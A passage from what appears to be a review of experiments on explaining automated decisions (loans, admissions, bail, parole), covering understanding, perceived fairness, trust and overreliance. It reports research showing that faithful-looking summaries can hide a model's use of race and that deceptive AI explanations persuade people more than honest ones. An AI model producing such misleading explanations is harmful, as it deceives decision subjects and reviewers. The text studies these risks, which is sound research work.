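| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

People who could change the inputs answered about two more questions correctly, and people who saw the bar chart answered about one more. However, people with an interactive interface spent nearly five minutes longer than people with a static one. People who scrolled through a list of other applicants' results without any chart learned very little. Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces produced a significant improvement over the list, but by their own estimates, the black-box static version's gain of about half a question could easily be due to chance.

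The bar chart improved people's scores but didn't make them feel that they understood the algorithm any better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed people how complex the algorithm was, or that it was hard enough to read that it lowered their confidence. Participants who described themselves as good with technology rated their understanding about 0.6 points higher but didn't score any better. Participants with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right but didn't rate their understanding higher. Together with Chromik and colleagues' results, this means that self-ratings can show a gain in understanding that is mostly imaginary or fail to show a real one.

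None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Some participants wrote that they disliked a machine making the final decision, however well it did so, or that it couldn't allow for exceptions. One wanted an interview to argue their case with an admissions officer. Better information about the algorithm doesn't address any of these complaints.

The black-box interactive version is close to Huang and Grote's proposal that people should be able to put their own questions to a model. It produced most of the improvement that people got from the full white-box interactive version, without disclosing any of the algorithm's weights. This is good news for a lender that wants to keep its formula private, but there are two reasons for caution. First, participants could try as many changes as they liked, whereas Huang and Grote accept that real applicants would get only a small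 number of questions. Second, the algorithm was linear, so the simple rules that people infer from a few trials were the right kind of rule. Chromik's participants could also try out invented borrowers, but on a model with interactions between features, and they finished barely ahead of guessing. The two quizzes were different, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the type of model is a plausible reason for the gap.

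People using the best interface still answered more than a third of the questions wrong, after spending 12 minutes on a model that uses only addition and multiplication.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

If simple formulas are easier to understand, lenders could publish them. Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read for themselves, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what readers gain from such a model. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

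The linear model had two versions. One used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula with its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so for almost every apartment the groups differed only in how the model was presented. In the first experiment, each participant guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the real price.

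People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but the result held when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to the American average. The lender's three-input formula is probably small enough to help its readers. Seeing the formula for a credit score with dozens of inputs might leave them worse at predicting the score than seeing no formula.

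This seems to conflict with Cheng's study, in which a 15-attribute formula did help. One likely reason is that Cheng's bar chart showed the arithmetic already done and each attribute's share of the result, while the apartment buyers had to multiply and add eight numbers themselves. How a formula is presented may therefore matter as much as whether people can see it.

The second half of the experiment tested whether people noticed errors. The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom despite the odd combination, so its price was far too high. People who could see this formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, although in theory seeing it put them in a better position to spot the problem.

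Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. In one, participants estimated all the prices themselves before learning that there was a model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the other, some participants saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. Without the message, people who saw the formula did worse again. The researchers conclude that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

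A pilot study revealed another possible cause. People who had seen the two-feature formula began to give estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction. They had apparently learned its weights and were using them to price apartments themselves. If so, understanding the model would make people more likely to repeat its mistakes.

These participants were acting as operators, and a refused applicant is unlikely to adopt the lender's view of her so readily. Still, the warning message fits Huang and Grote's suggestion that lenders ask applicants to check their records, since a letter setting out the formula, the weights and the average applicant's score would give her more to read before she reached the wrong figure. If applicants are distracted as the apartment buyers were, the lender should print the applicant's recorded values first and explain the model's workings only to people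 who ask. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend the same for operators.

### Which format people like and which they learn from

Experiments that compare several explanation formats should help a lender choose between them. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested four: each feature's importance to the model overall, each feature's contribution to one prediction, the most similar past cases, and counterfactuals. A control group got no explanation. In one task, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

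Wang and Yin had every participant judge 32 cases, first alone and then again after seeing the model's prediction. At the end, they tested how well participants understood the model. They also assessed other goals, such as whether participants trusted the model when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. The effects of explanations differed widely between the familiar subject and the unfamiliar one, which makes it hard to recommend one format for every subject. A refused borrower is in a mixed position because she knows her own finances very well but probably knows little about what predicts default.

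Other comparisons measure what people prefer. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021), people chose between explanations that differed in several ways at once. Market researchers use this method to work out how much each difference matters. Some explanations listed the factors that had led to a decision and others were counterfactuals, and they mentioned either three or six features. The decisions concerned either online advertisements or loans.

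Counterfactuals were generally unpopular, despite researchers' enthusiasm for them, except after bad news such as a refused loan. Ramon and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to prefer statements about what is the case to statements about what isn't. After a refusal, a counterfactual describes how the applicant could have got the loan, so the same preference makes it more appealing. People also tolerated a moderate amount of detail, and for loans they wanted specific facts rather than broad categories.

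The people who most need an explanation are probably more willing than others to receive a counterfactual, but a lender can't conclude from this that counterfactuals help them understand the decision. An applicant may welcome the sentence "If your income had been 58,000, we would have approved you", but can't work out from it that an income of 50,000 would have been enough with card use of 22%.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 participants multiple-choice questions about short passages of text. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and gave one of seven kinds of explanation, or none. Participants rated examples of similar cases, sentences that named the most relevant feature, and counterfactuals as more explainable than a table of probabilities. People who gave higher ratings also tended to trust the assistant more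 and to get more answers right.

This supports the ratings less than it seems to. Silva and colleagues say they did not test for causation. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, and filled in the final questionnaire only afterwards, so those who had done well may have liked the assistant more for that reason. Answering a question correctly also doesn't show that someone could predict what the assistant would suggest next. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and tested them on pilot participants first, so a lender's automatic explanations might not do as well.

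People can find explanations helpful and still perform worse with them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), in which researchers summarize their own experiments, describes a task based on academic peer review, where people had to match papers to suitable reviewers. Some participants saw passages highlighted by popular explanation methods. Most of them believed the highlights were helpful, but as a group they made significantly worse matches.

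### Who took part

Most of the evidence comes from people who answer surveys for money. Cheng and colleagues recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $3 on average for about 20 minutes. They analysed responses from 199 workers after excluding three who failed an attention check. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's 3,800 participants all came from the same website and were paid between $1 and $2.50. Chromik and colleagues recruited their online participants on Prolific, a similar site, and paid them £3.75, while their supervised participants came from a university mailing list and were mostly under 25.

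These people are better educated than many of those whom a lender or welfare agency turns down. Chromik and colleagues required their online participants to have a degree, and those participants still got only a third of the questions right. In Cheng's study, the advantage of one interface over another didn't depend on whether people had a degree. This is weak evidence that the better formats would be better for everyone, because with about 40 people per interface, the study could have missed quite a large difference.

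The low stakes are a more obvious worry. Someone who has just been refused a mortgage would presumably read more carefully than someone paid a few dollars to look at invented students. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by paying a bonus of up to $3 for correct answers. Chromik's two groups give a rough idea of how much extra effort helps. Supervised participants spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes for those working alone. The supervised group's wrong answers were closer to the truth, but on average they got only 0.2 more questions right. Care alone may not help much if the model is complicated, although having a moderator present is a poor substitute for needing the money.

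None of these three experiments gave participants an explanation of a decision about themselves. Cheng's participants studied made-up applicants, Chromik's decided whom to lend to, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's priced apartments. They could spot a wrong figure only if it looked odd, whereas people who check their own files can draw on what they know about themselves.

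## Experiments on trust and perceived fairness

Cheng and colleagues found that people who learned more about an admissions algorithm did not trust it more. Lenders and lawmakers, by contrast, often expect explanations to make automated decisions seem fairer. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) write that such claims are common but seldom specific. They cite a review of more than 100 publications on the aims of explainable AI, only some of which gave empirical evidence for their claims.

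If explanations do make people more accepting, it matters why. The refused applicant might accept her letter because it persuades her that the lender assessed her correctly, or simply because she likes getting reasons, in which case she would accept a mistaken refusal just as readily. An experimenter can separate these possibilities only by explaining both good and bad decisions and comparing people's reactions, and many experiments on perceived fairness include only one kind of decision.

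### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists have studied the perceived fairness of human decisions since the 1970s and divide it into several kinds. Distributive fairness is whether people think the person deserved the outcome. Procedural fairness concerns the process, such as whether the decision maker applied the same rules to everyone and whether anyone could correct a mistake. Informational fairness concerns the reasons people are given, and interpersonal fairness concerns how respectfully they are treated. The refused applicant could rate the lender's procedure as fair because it uses one formula for everybody, and still complain that its letter didn't explain the refusal.

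When an experiment finds that explanations raise informational fairness, it shows mainly that people noticed the explanations and found them adequate. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), which used a loan application as its example, measured informational fairness by asking people whether the system "explains decision-making procedures thoroughly" and whether they had enough information to judge the procedures. People who received no explanation can hardly agree. Some of the trust questions also begin by reminding people of the explanations they have read.

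### Explanations compared with human review and appeals

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested which parts of an automated process make it seem fair. The 267 participants each read about Kim, an imaginary customer whose bank had refused a loan. People who get a bad result themselves tend to rate the process as less fair, so the researchers told the story in the third person and left out Kim's age and gender. They varied four features of the story.

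| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Only a list of the facts Kim had supplied, or the weight of each fact as well as changes that would have got Kim the loan |
| Human oversight | None, or a bank employee checks cases where the system has low confidence |
| Right to contest | None, or Kim can object and add information for the same system to reconsider, or a new person decides afresh from the original information |
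| Stakes | A holiday, or a home |

The experiment tested 24 combinations of features, with about 11 people reading each. Explanations had a large effect on perceived informational fairness, accounting for about 22% of the variation that the other features left unexplained. They also seem to have had a partial effect on perceived procedural fairness, by making the process look more consistent. The right to contest clearly raised perceived procedural fairness, whichever form it took. Human oversight made no detectable difference, and a further statistical test gave moderate evidence that it has no effect. The results were much the same for the holiday and the home, although participants considered the home more important.

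Both kinds of fairness predicted how fair people thought the process was overall, but the coefficient for procedural fairness was about three times as large (0.87 against 0.27). A bank that wants to seem fair would therefore probably gain more from an appeals process than from a better letter. The evidence on appeals is mixed, however. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness.

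The right to contest also had less effect than the average suggests. Participants gave separate ratings, from −3 to 3, for whether Kim had a voice in the process and whether Kim could influence the outcome.

| Kim's right to contest | Voice in the process | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Fresh decision by a new person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

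Every figure is negative, so even people who read that Kim could appeal tended to think Kim had little say. In their comments, 47 participants asked for some way to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person. The researchers had not planned the analyses of these separate ratings in advance, so these findings are less certain than the main results.

Other exploratory results suggest what participants were responding to. Explanations probably made the bank seem more consistent because people saw that every customer faced the same weights. They also raised ratings of informational fairness most among people who said they knew little about AI, who are presumably the least able to judge an explanation's quality. Adding a human check slightly lowered ratings of consistency and lack of bias. Some participants wrote that the process could not be biased because a computer ran it, which is a reason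 to approve of any automated decision, whether or not it is correct.

Yurrita and colleagues did not vary whether the bank was right to refuse Kim. Their experiment shows what people like in a decision process, but a bank could get the same ratings while refusing the wrong customers.

### The amount and style of information

The effect on informational fairness replicated a finding from *There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022), in which people rated a decision as more informationally fair when its explanation contained more information. Listing only the factors that the lender considered was no better than giving no explanation, so Yurrita and colleagues could use such a list as their "no explanation" version. People who rated informational fairness higher also tended to find the system more trustworthy.

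More information also led participants to question how the lender used particular factors. Yurrita and colleagues expected the same in their own experiment but did not find it. They suggest one reason may be that Schoeffer's lender used gender, which they had removed from their experiment because it is legally protected. If so, explanations prompted criticism of the lender that used gender and approval of the one that didn't, as one would hope. But the two experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence.

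Participants in *There Is Not Enough Information* wanted explanations to match their expectations and recommend something they could act on. They also wanted to know that a factor always pushed the decision in the same direction, as Chromik's participants had assumed. A lender with a complicated model could please customers by writing as if every factor did this, but its explanations would be less faithful to the model.

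Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation:

- input influence, a feature attribution written as text
- sensitivity, a counterfactual for each fact
- case-based, which describes the most similar earlier customer and what happened to them
- demographic, which gives statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

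Binns and colleagues wrote all the explanations themselves, for invented people who had received bad news about a loan, a promotion, car insurance or a frozen bank account. In one online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases with a single style of explanation, or none. The style made little difference, apart from a few effects, such as on how fair people found the process for loans. In a second experiment, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each with a different style of explanation. The style made a clear difference here, and case-based explanations did worst. People in an earlier interview study had objected that someone who resembles a past customer is still a different person.

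Like the 325 participants, most refused borrowers get one letter and have nothing to compare it with, so the lender's choice of explanation style would hardly affect how fair they think the decision is. Binns and colleagues suggest that people may get used to a single style and concentrate on the case. People may also have firm views about which facts a lender should use, and every style mentioned the same facts.

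People who said they understood the process were also more likely to say that the person deserved the outcome (a correlation of 0.36). But they were rating their own understanding, and Chromik's participants rated theirs highest just before they did badly on the test. An explanation might therefore make people more accepting by giving them a false sense of understanding. The correlation can't establish this, since people who agree with a decision may find it easier to believe they understand it.

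Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a later comparison of five explanation styles, including one that reported the findings of an audit. The explanations generally helped people understand the decision, but perceived fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. Loan applicants are therefore likely to call the process fair if they are approved and unfair if they are refused, whether or not the decision was correct.

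### Telling a fair model from an unfair one

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, varied the quality of the model. They used records from Broward County, Florida, to train a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. An existing commercial system for this task had often overestimated the risk for African Americans. They trained the model once on the raw records and once on records they had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the model's weight for being African American from 0.177 to −0.036 and hardly affected its accuracy (67.1% before, 67.6% after).

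Each of 160 American online workers judged six defendants. For each defendant, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and rated the software's fairness from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the raw model's prediction. Dodge and colleagues used the same four explanation styles as Binns and colleagues, but generated the explanations automatically from the real model.

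People rated the adjusted model as fairer than the raw one, and gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. Explanations of the individual prediction (sensitivity and case-based) exposed these cases better than descriptions of the model as a whole. Sensitivity explanations seemed to work best, since they could show directly that a defendant called Nolan would have got a different prediction if he had been white. Huang and Grote think this kind of counterfactual is enough to challenge a discriminatory decision.

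However, the advantage of the sensitivity style was statistically significant only after Dodge and colleagues accounted for participants' existing views on using race. The third of participants who considered using race fair or had no strong view rated the raw model no lower than the adjusted one. People who approved of machine learning in general gave higher fairness ratings, especially when they read a description of the whole model. Fairness ratings therefore partly measure participants' existing opinions.

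These participants had one great advantage over most decision subjects. The model used race openly, and the explanations included it.

### How an accurate summary can omit the real reason

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications, 50 from each of two ethnic groups, and its model refuses everyone in one group and approves everyone in the other. Most of the refused applicants live in the north of the city, and most of the approved applicants live in the south.

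| | Lives in the north | Lives in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Refused group | 48 | 2 |
| Approved group | 1 | 49 |

The lender could explain its model with the rule "we refuse applicants who live in the north". The rule gives the same answer as the model for 97 of the 100 applicants, so by the usual measure it has a fidelity of 97%. But the model doesn't use addresses. A refused applicant who believed the rule and moved south would be refused again.

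In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation can hide a model's use of a forbidden fact even with perfect fidelity, meaning that it matches every decision the model makes. If the forbidden fact always occurs together with an acceptable one, a summary that uses only the acceptable fact will have perfect fidelity. A person who suspects discrimination needs to know what caused the decisions, which fidelity doesn't measure.

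Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such summaries mislead people. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail will flee or reoffend. The students felt most strongly that it should not use race or gender, and that it should use past jail terms and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. They wrote three summaries of it as sets of if-then rules, with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%. They then showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of the summaries, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

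| Rules the students saw | Include race and gender | Include jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Summary | No | No | 70% |
| Summary | No | Yes | 88% |

The model and its decisions were the same for everyone, so only the choice of facts in the summary can explain the difference. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the summaries described correlations rather than causes, but the summaries still misled them. The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between about 10% and 70% or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

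These students acted as officials deciding whether to adopt a system. They had legal training and at least some familiarity with bail decisions, so lay people would probably be at least as easy to mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) points to a similar danger outside decisions about people, where explanations from a deceptive system can strengthen belief in misinformation.

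As one remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students ask for summaries from different angles, including how the model treated people of different races, and only one trusted the model. This supports Huang and Grote's proposal that people should be able to ask a model their own questions, but the sample was very small, and the students had already named race as a concern, so they knew what to ask.

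### Explanations with no content

An explanation might also increase trust even if it contains no information. If so, a lender could satisfy people with filler.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment in which explanations never increased the trust that people reported. The experiment used classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Participants saw faithful explanations, random explanations or none. Explanations lowered reported trust in the best classifier and made no difference for the worst, which people distrusted regardless. The researchers also inferred trust from how people changed their own answers after seeing the classifier's. On this measure, trust was highest when the 76% classifier came with faithful explanations, and mistrust was highest when the same classifier came with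 random ones.

Those participants saw many predictions and could often tell whether one was right. People seem easier to satisfy when they can't check. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) gave people systems that supposedly adapted to them but did nothing. The description alone raised people's expectations and their belief that the system helped. This effect was clear when people were told the system responded to signals from their body, but not when they were told it responded to their errors, perhaps because they could compare that claim with their own input.

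That experiment tested descriptions of a system rather than explanations of decisions, so its results are only suggestive. But a borrower normally sees a single decision and can't find out whether the lender's model is any good. She can check only claims about herself, such as a letter's statement that she uses 30% of her card limits, and not a reference to the lender's "advanced risk assessment".

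### The average effect on trust

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pools earlier studies and reports a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust. The correlation is statistically significant but weak, with explainability accounting for less than 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied across studies, so the average may not apply to a particular system.

Recent experiments differ on whether explanations increase trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied a program that searches for the best settings for a task. People trusted it more with explanations than without, whether these were rules, pictures or ordinary language. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, and the researchers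 suspect they were too long or complicated. Contrastive explanations, which cover only why the program did one thing rather than another, produced more trust than full ones, although people didn't consistently prefer them.

An average like 0.194 doesn't show whether explanations help, because more trust in a bad system raises it too. Many researchers argue that explanations should instead aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that is high when a system deserves it and low when it doesn't. Yurrita and colleagues apply the same idea to fairness ratings. Suppose people rate their trust in a reliable lender and an unreliable lender at 4 out of 7 each. One explanation letter raises both scores to 5, while another raises the reliable lender's score to 5 and lowers the unreliable lender's to 2. The first letter raises average trust and the second lowers it, but only the second helps people choose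 a lender.

Calibration is a good aim for an operator, who deals with the same system every day. It is less useful to a decision subject if it concerns only the system as a whole. If 95% of a lender's decisions are correct, a well-calibrated borrower will assume that her own refusal is probably correct too. The applicant whose file contains the wrong card utilisation would therefore let the error stand. She needs grounds for doubt about her own case, and accurate information about the lender's general reliability would discourage her from looking for them. Dodge's results are more promising, since explanations of individual predictions did help people identify the unfair ones.

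### When fewer complaints are good news

People who feel fairly treated may be less likely to object, which gives organisations a practical reason to care about perceived fairness. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, summarise older research on human decisions, which found that people tend to see a procedure as fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest the decision. This perception can affect how fair they think the outcome is, how they feel about the organisation, and whether they accept or contest the decision. People also see an appeal as less fair if the original decision maker hears it.

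Having a right of appeal can make people less inclined to use it. Yurrita's participants rated the bank's procedure more highly merely because they had read that Kim could contest the refusal. Nobody in the story appealed, and participants had no evidence that an appeal would succeed. A bank could get the same improvement in ratings from an appeals process that almost never changes a decision.

Fewer complaints can mean that people have understood a correct decision, or that people with good grounds to complain have given up. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. When it gives no reasons, 200 people complain, including 40 of those it wrongly refused. If complaints fall to 100 after it starts sending explanations, the total alone doesn't show how many of the wrongly refused people still complain.

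| | No reasons | Explanations that inform | Explanations that pacify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints from people rightly refused | 160 | 62 | 90 |
| Complaints from people wrongly refused | 40 | 38 | 10 |
| Total complaints | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Share with good grounds | 20% | 38% | 10% |

Informative explanations have spared nearly a hundred people a pointless appeal, but have also deterred two appeals that should have succeeded. With pacifying explanations, thirty people who should have won have dropped out. Complaints to the lender halve in both cases, and neither counting them nor asking customers whether they feel satisfied would reveal the difference. If its reviewers usually reach the right answer, the lender could tell from the proportion of complaints that succeed, which would rise with informative explanations and fall with pacifying ones.

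The fairness experiments above cannot fill in this table for a real lender, because they recorded ratings and not whether people would complain. They do suggest that an explanation is likely to inform people only if it contains something that differs between a right decision and a wrong one, such as the figures in their own file or a statement that another race would have changed the result. General reassurance about the process would be the same in both cases.

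Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that researchers should study the effect of explanations on perceived fairness together with people's ability to contest, rather than treat explanations as ends in themselves. Like Selbst and Barocas, they want organisations to explain the choices behind a system, such as why they used a particular data source and what harm using it might do, but in a form that decision subjects or their lawyers can use. Such explanations would help somebody who thinks a lender's model is unfair to people like her.

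## Experiments on overreliance

A refused applicant who complains to her lender depends on a reviewer who will probably see the system's score. Experiments on overreliance put lay people in the reviewer's position. Volunteers see a case and a system's advice, sometimes with an explanation, and make the decision. They aren't deciding about their own lives, but their behaviour matters to decision subjects for two reasons. First, anyone who reviews an appeal is an operator, so whatever makes operators accept wrong advice also makes them more likely to uphold wrong refusals. Second, people now ask chatbots whether a refusal looks right or an appeal is worth the effort, which makes them operators of a system that advises them on their own cases.

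### Measuring overreliance

Take a loan officer who reviews 100 applications with advice from a system that is wrong about 20 of them. Her overreliance is the share of those 20 in which she follows the advice. She might do as follows with and without explanations:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
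| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 |
| Overreliance | 50% | 70% |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the system more often, whether it is right or wrong. She makes more correct decisions because the system is usually right, so counting only correct decisions would make the explanations look like a success. If she always followed the system, she would make 80 correct decisions but catch none of its mistakes, even though the purpose of an appeal is to catch them.

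An overreliance figure also needs a baseline. On a yes-or-no question, someone who ignores the advice and tosses a coin will still agree with half of the wrong advice, and some people would have made the same mistake without advice. Researchers therefore compare people who see the same advice with and without explanations, and often add a group that gets no advice.

### What explanations do to agreement

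The existing evidence that explanations help people catch a system's errors was weaker than it looked, according to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Many researchers had hoped explanations would help because a bad reason would stand out. In the earlier studies the paper reviewed, people did better with an explained system than alone, but the system alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the system 75%, and the system alone 87%. The explanations might have improved people's judgement, or merely persuaded them to defer to a more accurate system.

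Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Everyone who got the system's advice also saw how confident the system was, and some saw an explanation too. The explanations were highlighted words or, for the logic questions, written arguments, and human experts supplied some of them. On all three tasks, people with advice did better than either people or the system alone, but those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the advice and the confidence figure. Explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

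In a pilot study with 150 people, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they were more accurate overall when they saw the evidence for only one. Bansal and colleagues then tried explaining the second answer only when the system was unsure, which didn't significantly improve accuracy.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that explanations had no clear effect on how accurate people were or how often they followed an AI system's advice. They asked 300 people to predict either whether defendants would reoffend or whether people had a high income, and gave 200 of them advice, in some cases with an explanation generated by Anchors. The advice made people more accurate about income but not about reoffending. People followed right advice more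 often than wrong advice, with or without an explanation. Only 14 of the 200 were more accurate than the system, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanation.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt reviewers who say they looked at a case independently. The researchers could classify comments on strategy from 135 advised participants. Of these, 80 said they had used the facts of the case and didn't mention the system, while 16 said they had mainly followed it. Yet participants did better when the system happened to be more accurate on the 50 cases they saw, though some of this may be because cases that are easy for a system are easy for people too.

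The type of explanation may not matter much. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023), 559 people rated how likely defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Some saw only a model's risk score, and others also saw Shapley values or counterfactuals. The two kinds of explanation improved different aspects of how people judged the model, but neither was enough to make people's own predictions accurate, fair and reliable all at once.

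### Predicting the system or making the decision

In many tests of understanding, including those by Cheng and by Chromik and their colleagues, people predict what a model will do. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the decision people would actually face. They suspected that it gives misleading results. People must study a system's explanations to predict what it will do, but can ignore them when making a decision.

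In two experiments, people saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated system judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was wrong about six of them. Its judgements were explained with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people knew the correct answer and predicted the system's judgement. In the other, 102 people judged the plates themselves, most of them with the system's advice.

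| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the system | 64% | 64% |
| Trust when predicting the system (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making the decision (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The question had only two answers, so anyone who was wrong when the system was wrong had agreed with it. Overreliance was therefore 37% with similar plates and 52% with ingredients. The prediction scores did not show this difference. People who made the decisions themselves trusted the ingredient lists more and found them more helpful, although they accepted more of the system's errors when shown the lists.

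Explanations helped overall in this experiment. Buçinca and colleagues report that people decided correctly 74% of the time with explained advice, 68% with unexplained advice and 46% with no advice. The last two groups had fewer than 20 people each, but the main results held when the researchers repeated both experiments. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may improve decisions only when the subject is highly intuitive, which could account for the benefit here. Most people can tell churros from sweet potato fries, but few can tell from a list of previous convictions that a prediction is wrong.

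Predicting the lender's model is likewise only a proxy for the decision that a refused applicant faces, which is whether to appeal.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reason why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. People weigh up, often without noticing, whether to do a task themselves, check the AI's advice or accept it. Accepting it takes no effort. An explanation makes checking worthwhile only if checking then takes much less effort than doing the task, and in many experiments it didn't. Reading a system's argument about a passage of text, for instance, is about as much work as reading the passage.

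One experiment tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI, using mazes with four possible exits so that a person guessing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time. A simulated system suggested an exit and was wrong in one maze out of five. For some participants it also drew its path through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the exit was wrong. Among 340 people, the drawn path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily on their own. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side.

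The same path written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because tracing the words through the maze was hard work. Another version made errors obvious by turning the path blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. In a further experiment with 114 people, participants relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

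A path through a maze is unusually easy to check because the maze is on the screen. A loan officer reviewing the refused applicant's appeal can check the feature attribution in a minute and will find nothing wrong, since the formula did take off five points for card use of 30%. But he needs her card statements to discover that the 30% is wrong. The applicant can check the figure more easily and may get the loan if it is wrong, which is another reason to ask her to confirm her records. The lender could also show the reviewer any statement she sends next to the recorded figures.

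A lender could instead make reviewers put in more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did this, for example by making people wait before seeing an explanation. People followed less wrong advice but also less right advice, and performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues cite another experiment in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. This resembles one arrangement Wachter and colleagues describe for challenges under the GDPR, in which a person decides afresh and ignores the algorithm.

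### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

The explanations so far concerned a system's advice about one case. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether people make fairer decisions when they know how biased a system is in general. They recruited 48 Americans with no special expertise, half of them Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to a series of prisoners under three conditions, in varying order:

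- alone
- with a recommendation from an AI system to grant or deny parole
- with a recommendation and a chart of the system's ethnic bias, including how much each fact about the prisoners contributed to it.

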